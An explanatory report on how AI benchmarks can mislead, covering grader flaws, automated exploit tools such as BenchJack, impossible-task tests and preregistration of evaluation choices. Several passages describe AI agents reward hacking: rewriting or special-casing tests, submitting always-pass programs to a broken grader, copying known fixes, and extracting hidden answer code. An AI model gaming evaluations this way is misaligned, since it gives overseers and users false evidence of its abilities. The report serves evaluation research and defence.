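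A positive control can pass at release and fail later. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section, which lowered one agent's measured performance there by 28 percentage points. Rerunning a reference solution before each evaluation would have revealed the problem. Without this check, evaluators have to work out from failed runs whether a task is hard or unfair. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) suggests running an agent five times and checking what the failures have in common.

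Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, adds two controls closer to the boundary between success and failure. An agent that states the required answer without doing the required work must fail, and an answer in an acceptable alternative spelling must pass. To test such controls, Chen introduced seven kinds of fault into graders. The controls, together with five checks on the grader's side effects, detected all seven kinds and 54 of 57 specific cases, with no false alarm on the repaired grader.

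The checks also exposed a real fault. To work out the expected result of a task, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and carries out the reference solution in it, but it never restores what the agent left there. This is harmless in τ-bench's own program, which doesn't use the database again after scoring. Chen's program, however, graded each run afterwards, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Correcting this over 4,320 runs lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. A silent agent would have revealed the fault by passing the database check, whereas a reference solution would not have, because it is supposed to pass.

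*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes another case where a positive control would not have helped. An agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers, and the grader checked whether the replacement agreed with the original. But the original was broken and reported success for every input the agent tried. The agent noticed, wrote a program that always reported success, and received full marks. The original, used as a positive control, would have agreed with itself perfectly, but a constant program submitted in advance as a trivial system would have exposed the fault.

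Reference solutions also can't reveal faults in code they don't run. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a tool for topping up mobile data is described as checking that the phone line is active, but the check is switched off. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reports that no reference solution reaches this fault. In runs built to reach it, the grader rewarded the improper top-up and failed a repaired version of the tool.

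### Building the attack before release

The six trivial systems in the table use no information about the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, a tool that builds systems to target the grader directly. BenchJack directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and trace where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then looks for known types of flaw and writes a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation.

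BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose varied tasks have no single weakness in common. The flaws fall into eight classes, and Wang and colleagues turned them into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark developers.

| Class of flaw | One of the checks against it |
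|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grading code outside the agent's environment |
| The answers are within the agent's reach | Keep reference answers out of the agent's files |
| The grader runs the agent's text as code | Treat everything the agent submits as data |
| An LLM judge can mistake the output for instructions | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends |
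| Text matching is too loose | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| Some tasks earn credit without a check of the content | Run an agent that returns nothing on every task |
| The grader relies on results the agent could have written | Copy the agent's files out before inspecting them |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | Limit internet access to the sites the task requires |

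The number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, and the near-perfect scores came from a few design faults that affected nearly every task. Those scores also show what is possible rather than typical, because BenchJack could read the benchmark's source code and aimed only for a high score. Still, models under test do sometimes take such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes already in the projects' records.

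Under the checklist, a task that gives an empty reply any credit is flawed and the developer should repair it, which is a stricter rule than rescaling the score. By this rule, 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks need repair, even though asking an agent to refuse an improper request is a valid test. Repair is better where possible, because rescaling subtracts the floor but leaves the faulty tasks in place. Rescaling is useful for evaluators who have to use a benchmark as it is.

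The last part of the checklist covers adversarial tests before release. Reviewers read the scoring code and ask what would happen if the agent controlled each input. Then a team attacks the whole process, from setting up a task to recording its score.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether repairs last. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, and the original attacks almost entirely stopped working. But BenchJack found new attacks on the patched versions, and the patch had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Repeated rounds of attack and repair then brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds. On several of the others, the agent and the grader ran in the same place, which no small patch could change. Zero means only that BenchJack found no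 more attacks. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so another attacker might still succeed.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

An evaluator can set tasks that are impossible to pass without a shortcut, instead of searching for shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with programming tasks by altering the tests to contradict the instructions. Suppose the instructions imply that a function should return 4 when given 2. In the "one-off" version, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The prompt tells the agent to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that seems wrong. An agent that does so scores zero, so the evaluator can void every pass without reading a transcript.

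Here the original correct solution has to fail, which reverses the usual control. Zhong and colleagues submitted both the original solution and an empty patch to each altered SWE-bench task, and removed any task that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. They also altered 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, but had no standard solutions to check them with.

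GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected output.

Replacing a looser prompt with the strict one cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting puzzles from 92% to 1%. GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of these puzzles when the loosest prompt's request to pass all the tests was removed and only the order not to modify them remained, so the models were not just following that request. The strict prompt helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and ask for human help lowered the rate further, to 9%, but had much less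 effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought passes close to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

These rates come from impossible tasks and don't carry over to ordinary ones, where an agent that can find the solution has less reason to cheat. A 76% rate doesn't mean that 76% of a model's other passes are void. The models are also from 2025. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which examined passes on ordinary benchmarks, found that rule-breaking generally increased with each generation of models until it fell with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

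The impossible tasks themselves needed better controls. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how models behave after training that rewards misconduct, excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. Some of these files did not compile. Both the correct solution and the empty patch fail when the test file is broken, so the task passes the check that Zhong and colleagues used. A better control would require the original solution to fail the altered test and still pass all the others.

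The puzzles have been the more reliable part, and researchers still use them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used them in 17 preregistered experiments with groups of agents. The method could also work outside code. On the chapter-summary benchmark, an evaluator could ask for a summary of chapter 31 of a book with only 30 chapters, and any summary the grader accepted would be a void pass.

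*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that can also be solved honestly, and judges classify each solution as honest or not. Of the seven models, Kimi K2.5 cheated least often, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, at 76.1%. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rates by only about six percentage points on average. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than impossible tasks are, but a pass is not automatically invalid, so the result depends on the judges.

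In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter takes ImpossibleBench as evidence of a problem that better benchmarks are unlikely to solve, because academics and companies both gain from high scores and lose little when the scores prove unsound. He would rather measure how much the systems help their users. Such studies avoid many of the faults described here, but they are rare and can't replace a pass-or-fail test before release.

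### Trivial systems nobody thought of

The trivial floor covers only the systems in the stated set. Adding another system can raise the floor but never lower it, so any measured floor is a lower bound on the best score a system without the ability could get. Krishna and colleagues raised theirs from 33.3 to 58.9 by mixing copied sentences with random ones, and Zheng and colleagues' misleading constant reply raised the floor of AlpacaEval 2.0 by far more. The agent asked to replace the broken version-number program found a trivial solution that the task's developers had apparently never tried. An evaluator who reports a floor of 0.38 therefore has to name the systems that produced it, so that others can try the missing ones.

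## How much can choices made after the results improve a score?

An evaluator can measure the trivial floor carefully, set the bar well above it, and still announce a pass for a system that falls short. The summarising system in the first section scored 68% against a bar of 70%. Changing the rule for combining its three attempts, one of many choices open to the evaluator, raised the score to 80%.

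| Choice | What the evaluator could do after seeing 68% |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Reword the instruction and run the system again |
| Model version | Switch to a release that does better on these chapters |
| Temperature | Try several settings and keep the best |
| Seed | Repeat the run with new random numbers until one passes |
| Retries | Give the system another attempt at each chapter it failed |
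| Parsing | Accept summaries that the scoring code rejected for their format |
| Exclusions | Drop chapters that now look unfair |
| Judge | Replace the grading model or reword its rubric |
| Metric | Count a chapter as done if any attempt succeeded |
| Stopping point | Add chapters while the average is below the bar, and stop once it is above |
| Bar | Decide that 65% was a sensible requirement all along |

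Few of these changes would look improper on their own, and small ones can be enough to reach the pass mark. Suppose a system succeeds on 140 of 200 items (70%) and the pass mark is 75%. If the evaluator drops 14 of the 60 failed items, the score rises to 140/186, or 75.3%. An evaluator who looks for flaws in the 60 failed items will probably find something wrong with at least 14 of them.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

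Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" and ran a real experiment to show how much such choices can distort a result. Students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date than students who had listened to another song, after an adjustment for their fathers' ages. The difference was statistically significant by the usual standard.

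The usual significance threshold, p < .05, is supposed to let through 5% of false effects. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 data sets that contained no effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom in collecting and analyzing the data would still find one.

| The researcher may | False effects found |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related measures or average them | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
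| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or none | 12.6% |
| Do all of these | 60.7% |

Choosing when to stop collecting data can, by itself, produce many false positives. In a simulation, a researcher who started with ten observations per group, tested again after each new one, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group found a false effect 22% of the time.

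This simulated researcher tries everything and keeps what works. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that most researchers don't do this but still have the same problem. Let *y* be the data and φ the choices that define an analysis, so that *T*(*y*; φ) is the result. A researcher who registers φ in advance computes one *T*. A researcher who is "fishing" computes *T* for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a case in between, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the researcher computes a single result but would have chosen a different analysis if the data had been different.

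Their example is an experiment on whether Democrats and Republicans solve a maths problem better when it is about health care or the military. If a difference appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. In each case the researcher runs one sensible test and can truthfully deny having tried any others.

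An evaluator who looks for faults only after a disappointing score can also bias the score upward. Suppose the evaluator would have accepted 76% without checking the parser, but the score is 68%. The evaluator then reads the rejected summaries, finds several good ones in an unexpected format and repairs the code. The repair may well be right, but the same code may also have accepted some bad summaries, and nobody has checked for those.

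Gelman and Loken add that the problem would be minor when true differences and samples are large and measurements are precise. A system that scores 95% against a pass mark of 70% will pass under almost any reasonable configuration. Choices made after the results matter most when the score is close to the pass mark.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs and moved bars

Suppose a benchmark has 200 independent items and a bar of 75%, so that a system needs 150 successes. One system has a true success rate of 0.70, meaning that it succeeds on 70% of such items in the long run, and should fail. Another has a true rate of 0.80 and should pass. With a true rate *p* and *n* items, the standard deviation of the score (roughly its typical distance from the true rate) is

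√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

or 3.2 percentage points for the weaker system. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes, puts the weaker system's chance of reaching 150 at 7.0% and the better system's at 96.6%.

If the evaluator repeats the run and reports only the best result, the weaker system needs only one lucky run to pass. If each run uses new items, its chance of failing ten runs in a row is 0.9305¹⁰, or 0.49, so it passes at least once 51% of the time.

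| What the evaluator reports | True rate 0.70 passes | True rate 0.80 passes | A pass favours the better system by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, bar at 75% | 7% | 97% | 14 to 1 |
| Best of ten runs, bar at 75% | 51% | nearly 100% | 2 to 1 |
| One run, bar lowered to 70% | 53% | nearly 100% | 2 to 1 |
| One run, bar set just below the score | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The last column shows how strong the evidence from a pass is. A buyer who starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be the weaker or the better one can be 93% sure that it is the better one after it passes a single fixed run, but only 66% sure if the pass was the best of ten runs. Lowering the bar by five points weakens the evidence about as much as the nine extra runs do. If the evaluator set the bar after seeing the score, the pass provides no evidence and the buyer is still at 50%.

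The gain from picking the luckiest run depends on the number of items. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, or five points with 200 items and one point with 5,000. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in prediction tasks that involve no generated text. Reporting the best of ten seeds added an average of 0.016 to a score on which guessing earns 0.5 and perfection earns 1, and reporting the best of 100 added 0.026. The effect nearly disappeared in datasets of 5,000 examples. Generation benchmarks are often much smaller because each item costs more to run and grade.

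### Reruns on the same items

The figure of 51% assumes new items in every run. Evaluators usually run the same ones again, and then part of the luck stays fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Data variance comes from which questions happened to end up in the benchmark, and prediction variance comes from a system answering the same question differently each time. If a summariser always succeeds on some chapters and always fails on the others, rerunning it gives it no further chance to pass. If it has the same 70% chance of success on every chapter, ten reruns give it as many chances to pass as ten new benchmarks would. Its chance of passing at least once in ten reruns is therefore between 7% and 51%, depending on how much its results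 vary from run to run.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used three models, two temperature settings and two harnesses (the software that passes tasks to a model and gives it tools). The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

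DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the R2E-Gym harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula above gives 2.1 points for new items. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the nano-agent harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, where the formula gives 2.2. Squaring the ratio of the measured standard deviation to the formula's shows that reruns reproduced about half of the total variance for the first agent and about a quarter for the second. In the example with 200 items, the weaker system would have about a 32% chance of passing at least once in ten reruns with the first proportion and about 22% with the second. Both figures are rough, since ten runs are few for estimating a standard deviation. Even so, reporting the best of ten would multiply false passes by three to five.

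Averaging the ten runs instead makes the test stronger. If reruns account for half the variance, the weaker system's average reaches 75% only about 2% of the time, while the better system's reaches it about 99% of the time. The evaluator must have committed to averaging, because extra runs weaken the test when the evaluator can choose among them.

A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An evaluator could have made either model look like the better one by choosing which run to report.

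The rule on retries usually matters more than a lucky seed. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems at the first attempt in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that its score rises to 52.9% if any success in five attempts counts and falls to 15.5% if all five must succeed. If every problem had been equally hard for the agent, it would have solved 88% of them within five attempts. The rise was much smaller because it kept failing many of the same problems.

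### Choices that more items can't average out

Changing the prompt, temperature setting or harness can change the true rate itself, while changing the seed affects only the random variation in the score. A larger benchmark then measures the new rate more precisely. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a simulation to show that the usual margins of error miss the true value more often as the number of items grows, because they leave out the variation due to the choice of prompt and judge. It also cites a 2024 finding that reordering the answer options on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

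The size of these effects is hard to predict. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, while lowering it from 0.2 to zero had no detectable effect on Devstral-2. The harness had a much larger effect on Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the problems in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. An evaluator could therefore have placed it above or below a 50% pass mark by choosing the harness.

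The effects of changing a judge's setup are just as uneven. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct grades by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, while changing the judge's temperature moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. With a different judge and a different system under test, the prompt's effect changed in size and, on hard questions, in direction. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the effect for each judge and each system.

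In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied text labelling, which is very close to a judge's work. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying the political position a text expresses. They used 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt to produce 13 million labels, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

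They then measured how often a researcher could get a chosen wrong answer by picking the right combination of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant effect. Where a true effect existed, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. They also estimated that a researcher who picked a reasonable combination at random, without seeking a particular answer, would reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with small ones.

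These errors concern relationships in survey-like data, so the percentages don't carry over to benchmark passes, but the pattern probably does. The error rate approached 70% near the threshold of significance, and a small choice can similarly reverse the verdict on a system when its score is near the pass mark. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could account for, so careful prompt-writing offers little protection on average. Even so, a handful of paraphrases is enough for someone who wants a particular result.

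### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, carried out a single experiment in every combination of a set of defensible choices. The question was whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to estimate a quantity closer to a number heard beforehand, even an irrelevant one. The choices were as follows:

| Choice | Options |
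|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | 3: high, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | 3: comparative, embedded or incidental |
| Estimation question | 5 |
| Treatment of outliers | 2: include or exclude |

Multiplying the options gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. For the models, the index ranged from below zero, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

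A researcher could therefore have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. Vaccaro points out that even checking several models offers little reassurance if the researcher chose them after seeing the results. A paper could truthfully describe consistent anchoring in three models from different families and leave out the six that behaved differently.

The simulation is an illustration, and Vaccaro draws no conclusion from it about whether language models show anchoring. Part of the spread must come from real differences between models and between questions, which would be findings rather than errors. Each version also uses only one of the five questions, whereas a careful study would pool them and get a narrower range. A determined search could find the extremes, but they don't indicate how far two honest researchers would typically disagree.

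Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed than experiments like this one, because a fixed test set and a standard metric leave fewer choices. That is fair for multiple-choice tests, but an evaluator of generated text who writes the prompts, the rubric and the parsing rules is about as exposed as Vaccaro's experimenter. Researchers who study people have to recruit and pay them again for every new version, while running another configuration of a language model takes seconds and costs cents. Vaccaro proposes a registration template for such experiments.

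### Two results from 2026 that depended on one rule

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

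| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

With a pass mark of 40 hours, a working week, the model would have failed under the first rule and passed under the other two. Leaving the runs out was not a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon. This is why the middle interval is so wide.

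METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, so it did not choose the 11.3-hour figure after seeing the results. It published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The other case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

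OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since its own products use both settings. But inspecting the harness was also the kind of search that Gelman and Loken had in mind, because the company would have had no reason to do it after a high score.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the benchmark's owner, tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. Each figure is the best of six settings for how much the model reasons, and the best setting differed between the harnesses. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the harness. The choice of setting mattered far more with the Standard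 harness, where the lowest score was 17.5%, than with the Provider Adapter, where it was 96.7%.

ARC Prize published all of these scores and explained that it uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Neither METR nor ARC Prize concealed any tuning. Their cases show how much a single rule can change a score when the evaluator discloses the rule.

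Despite this openness, others mixed the figures. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### How common are these practices?

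*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways a reported result can mislead without being outright fraud, including ten that mainly prevent others from checking it. Several match the choices in the table at the start of this section. A "golden seed" is the best of many random seeds, "prompt hacking" is choosing the best prompt afterwards, and "subset hacking" is narrowing the benchmark until one's own model wins. "Runtime hacking" and "harness hacking" are choosing the generation settings and the evaluation code afterwards. In "nerfing", the evaluator leaves the favoured system alone and puts less effort into tuning its rivals.

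Some of their examples show how large the effect can be. Choosing the best of 10,000 random seeds gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. One Llama model scored about 30% lower on MMLU under one evaluation harness than under two others because of very subtle differences in prompt format. When Google launched Gemini, it compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers with a rival's score obtained without one.

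Leech and colleagues also mark whether each practice could happen by accident. They consider this plausible for prompt hacking but not for harness hacking or subset hacking. That seems too strict for harness hacking, because an evaluator who repairs a harness after a bad score may sincerely believe they are only fixing a fault.

The catalogue proves that these practices exist, but Leech and colleagues say it doesn't estimate how common they are. They left that to later studies, and there still seems to be no general count for evaluations of language models. The available figures come from neighbouring fields. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. Leech and colleagues cite a finding that, among papers claiming that machine learning beats standard numerical methods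 for a class of physics equations, 79% had compared it with a weak version of those methods. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling texts with language models. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not address validating the model.

None of these figures can be used as an estimate of the share of benchmark passes that depend on a choice made after the results. Counting such passes from published reports would be difficult, because a report on a configuration that the evaluator fixed in advance can look exactly like a report on the best of fifty configurations. Baumann and colleagues also found that honest and manipulated analyses in their own field were almost impossible to tell apart once finished.

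## What must be fixed before the run, and how can others check it?

A report on a configuration fixed in advance can look exactly like a report on the best of fifty configurations, so the evidence that distinguishes them has to exist before the run. A dated registration provides that evidence if it is detailed enough for a second evaluator, using only the registration, to carry out the run and reach the same verdict from the same outputs.

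Horton and colleagues, who used language models in place of human subjects in economics, doubt that registration is worth the trouble. Vaccaro quotes them as writing that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". She replies that low cost makes it easier to search in secret for a good result, so registration has to supply the restraint that cost once did. She points out that literature reviews are also cheap to redo, and that researchers now widely register them in advance. Her reply is convincing about the risk, but registration doesn't make secret runs more expensive. It only makes it harder to change the rules after the official run, so Horton's objection still partly holds for anything the evaluator did before registering.

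### The fields of a registration

For the hypothetical benchmark of book chapters, the registration needs at least these entries:

| Field | Example of an entry | Risk if the field stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system can summarise chapters of English novels without factual errors | A pass on novels turns into a claim about contracts or medical notes |
| Model version | Dated identifier, host and dates of access | The host updates the model halfway through, or the evaluator switches to a better release |
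| Prompts | Full text of every message | "A standard prompt" could mean any of fifty wordings |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort | The evaluator tries several settings and keeps the best |
| Budget | 2,000 tokens of output and five minutes per chapter | A struggling system gets more time than its rivals had |
| Retries | Two after a network error, none after a refusal or a bad summary | A refusal becomes a "technical fault" and earns another attempt |
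| Task set | 200 chapters from a fixed list of 5,000 | Hard chapters disappear from the list |
| Seeds | A rule for deriving them once the system is final | The evaluator searches for a favourable draw |
| Number of runs | Three attempts per chapter | Runs continue until the average clears the bar |
| Grader | The judge's dated version, its rubric and the parsing code | A newer judge marks more generously |
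| Exclusions | Only chapters with a damaged source file | Failed chapters start to look unfair |
| Primary metric | Share of summaries that the judge marks as successes | The most flattering of several metrics becomes the headline |
| Combining rule | Mean of the three attempts, then mean of the chapters | One success in three starts to count as a pass |
| Bar | An aggregate of at least 70% | 65% turns out to have been enough |

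A model's name rarely identifies it, so Vaccaro's registration template has a field for the exact identifier ("gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4"). For a model accessed over the internet, the template also covers the interface version and access date, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a downloadable model, the evaluator records a checksum of the file and any quantisation (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory). The evaluator also records prompts word for word, because a paraphrase would fit many different prompts.

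The prompts don't have to be the same for every system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade all outputs by the same criteria, but accepts different prompts where the aim is to find out what each system can do. Results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of that model's abilities. If the prompts differ, the registration should state how much effort each system will get, so that the evaluator can't spend a week on the prompt for a favoured system and an hour on the prompt for another.

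Retries and exclusions need exact rules because the way refusals are handled can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a system refuses to summarise 20 of the 200 chapters because they contain violence, and succeeds on 130 of the other 180. If refusals count as failures, the system scores 65%. If the evaluator excludes those chapters, it scores 130/180, or 72%. If the evaluator retries the refused chapters and gets ten good summaries, it scores 140/200, exactly the 70% pass mark.

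The definition of the metric can matter just as much. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how widely posts spread on social media. Predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts gave an accuracy close to 100%, largely because so few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could have published only the first result and presented it as a success.

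A pass mark of 70% is also ambiguous. It can mean that the aggregate score must reach 70%, or that the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must. With 200 chapters and three attempts at each, a system must score about 75% to meet the stricter requirement.

Published evaluations often don't let readers recover even a simple rule for passing. In a 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, the developer of a registration tool reports reading all 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. The developer could work out the rule for passing in three of them, and only one gave a number. The developer has an interest in finding such gaps, because the appeal offers a remedy for them, but also published a record of each document for others to check.

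A form with a space for every decision doesn't guarantee precise answers. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their form in 90-minute sessions as each built a model to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several students listed options they might try and had to be reminded to choose one. Some named a metric without saying how they would average it over several classes. One forgot to set a random seed. Another registered a method of filling in missing answers and later decided that a different one was better, but kept to the original because of the plan. The sessions show that people who regularly build models can leave gaps in a plan until somebody points them out. They can't show how much the form improved anyone's results, because the study had no comparison group and the form's designers ran the sessions.

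A fully specified plan can still be criticized because any single configuration is arbitrary. Vaccaro accepts that one configuration can't show how a system would do under all the others, and suggests registering a set of configurations with a rule for combining the results. The evaluator of the chapter benchmark might register three prompts and two judges, which gives six versions, and require an average of at least 70% with no version below 65%. The report must then include all six results. The rule matters as much as the set, because if the system could pass whenever any of the six versions reached 70%, registering the plan wouldn't prevent a pass based on one lucky result.

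### Exploring without using up the test

Writing a good prompt or rubric usually takes several attempts, so the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The evaluator experiments by hand on two to five tasks, tunes the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The Network calls tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

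Those percentages are a rule of thumb that would suit the chapter benchmark badly. Using 25% of 200 chapters for the final test means testing on only 50. If each chapter gets three attempts and half the variance comes from differences between chapters, a system with a true success rate of 70% would reach a 75% pass mark by luck about 17% of the time on 50 chapters, compared with about 3% on all 200. The Network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share of the data. A few dozen chapters may be enough for choosing a prompt, which leaves most of them for the test.

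Hofman and colleagues divide the registration into two parts. In part A, completed before training any model, researchers state the research question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metrics and the simpler methods they will compare against. In part B, completed after training and tuning but before touching the test data, they record the final method, its settings and seeds, any earlier contact with the test data, and any departures from part A.

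The same two-step registration works for a generation benchmark. The evaluator first registers the claim, the metric and the pass mark, then tunes the prompt on separate chapters and registers the final prompt and settings. This way the evaluator can't lower the pass mark after learning how hard the chapters are, and doesn't have to commit to a prompt before testing it.

A plan can also set out different steps for different results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher registers in advance that if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, the prompts will get 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, harder items from a reserve set will replace the original ones. The pilot results can then change the design only in ways the researcher wrote down beforehand.

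### Task seeds and sampling seeds

The task seed determines which 200 of the 5,000 chapters the system will summarise. Others can repeat the draw exactly if the registration records the seed, the order of the list and the program that draws from it. The same seed would produce different chapters if the list were sorted by author instead of by title.

Fixing the sampling seed does not guarantee the same output when another company hosts the model. Computers round the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The host processes requests in batches, and a change in the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.40000, and the model writes "castle" if that word's probability is higher and "house" otherwise. If the probability comes out as 0.40001 in one batch and 0.39999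 in another, the model writes "castle" the first time and "house" the second. Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the summary changes too. At temperature zero, the same thing can happen when two words are almost tied for most likely.

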